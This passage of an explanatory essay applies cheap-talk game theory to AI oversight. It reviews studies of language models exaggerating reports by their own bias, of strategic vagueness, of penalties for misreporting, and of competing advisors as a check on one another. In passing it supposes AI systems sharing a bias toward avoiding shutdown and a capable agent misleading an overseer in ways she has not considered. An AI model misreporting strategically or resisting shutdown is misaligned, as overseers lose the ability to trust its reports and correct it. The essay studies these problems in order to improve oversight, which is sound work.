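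*Agents That Model Agents* (2026) applies the model to AI agents in communication networks and concludes that a wider channel can't make up for diverging aims. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that as AI systems grow more capable, incentives will probably become the more important limit on what they tell each other, and that general progress in AI may not remove this limit.

### What language models do in this game

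Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models play the speaker and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly stated the true number plus their own bias instead of using bands. At $b=0.01$, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale where 1 means a message reveals everything, the models scored between 0.82 and 0.96, although the theoretical maximum ranges from 0.18 to 0.53. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

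This is encouraging, but the models would not have benefited from exaggerating more covertly. The listener was a statistical program fitted to messages and true values, so it learned to subtract the bias. The researchers say their results don't show what these models would do when vagueness benefits them. An overseer can correct a constant exaggeration only if she can compare enough reports with the truth.

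Some of the models could be vague in the way the theory predicts. When told how many bands to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct band in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

The study also includes a case where the listener lost distinctions the speaker had made. With seven bands, GPT-5.5 stated the right ones in 80% of its messages, but the team's original software detected only two bands in use because it had put band numbers such as 7 on the same scale as values such as 0.51. None of the software's internal checks could have exposed the mistake, which the researchers found by going back to the text of the messages.

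*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a related case in which an AI system commits to a reporting policy before it sees the facts. A person has to guess a string of ones and zeros, and the system's objective is to get her to guess as many ones as possible. If the system picks the policy that best serves this objective, she can do at most one and a half times as well as she would without the system. If the digits are independent of one another, she gains nothing.

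A penalty for misreporting can help. In *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026), each speaker has a private reference point, such as an auditor's internal score, and incurs a penalty for reports that depart from it. Even a small penalty can bring communication close to full disclosure, although the listener never sees the reference point. The speaker may be worse off than if nobody had communicated, because its reports become increasingly inflated. The paper is about analysts and auditors, but a developer might try something similar by penalising a system when its reports differ from its own internal estimates. The developer would need a reliable way to read those estimates.

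### Comparing several speakers

Another remedy is to ask more than one speaker. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) describes work by Krishna and Morgan and by Battaglini, who showed that competing speakers can reveal the full truth even when their interests differ from the listener's. According to *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021), Ambrus and Lu later found that speakers with imperfect information can come arbitrarily close to full revelation if the range of possible states is large enough.

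In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to AI. They imagine a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each favouring a different company's drugs. Averaging the systems' aims cancels the favouritism and leaves the doctor's own aim. They prove that when some weighted average of the systems' aims is close to the user's, competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned system would.

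In one version of their model, she measures how well each system serves her on average and then uses only the best, so each has a reason to offer more than its rivals. An overseer who can't judge results couldn't make that comparison. Competition also wouldn't help if every system shared the same bias, such as a tendency to avoid being shut down. The proof also assumes that she uses the systems optimally and draws the right conclusions from what they tell her.

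Several speakers can also make up for a shortage of words if they divide the world differently. In the example with states A, B and D, suppose one honest system has a single word for A and D, while another has a single word for B and D. Each vocabulary is ideal for routine work, but neither has a word for D alone. When D occurs, one system says "A or D" and the other says "B or D", and only D fits both. Together, the two systems identify all three states without a mistake.

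The disagreement would help the overseer only if she took it seriously. If each system just said "A" or "B", as people usually would after years of routine work, she might assume that one of them had made an error. A majority vote among many systems would hide the disagreement. Copies of one model wouldn't disagree, because they would all merge the same states.

### States that are not on the list

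Both models assume that the speaker and the listener already know the same possibilities. In the first, the overseer knows that D exists and roughly how likely it is, and in Crawford and Sobel's, she knows the safety scale and how far the agent's aims differ from hers. Crawford and Sobel's model also assumes that she reasons as well as the agent does and can work out exactly how much it would exaggerate. A far more capable agent might find ways to mislead her that she hasn't considered.

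Neither model covers a concept that the listener cannot form. The invented reviewer had no idea that the agent's pattern existed, so she could not have given it a probability or a cost, or reserved a word for it. But she could have reserved a word for "none of our words fits this well". An honest agent could have used it without teaching her the concept, if it realised that the difference might change her decision. The agent would also need guidance on when to use the word, because many findings don't quite fit the existing words and she couldn't investigate them all.
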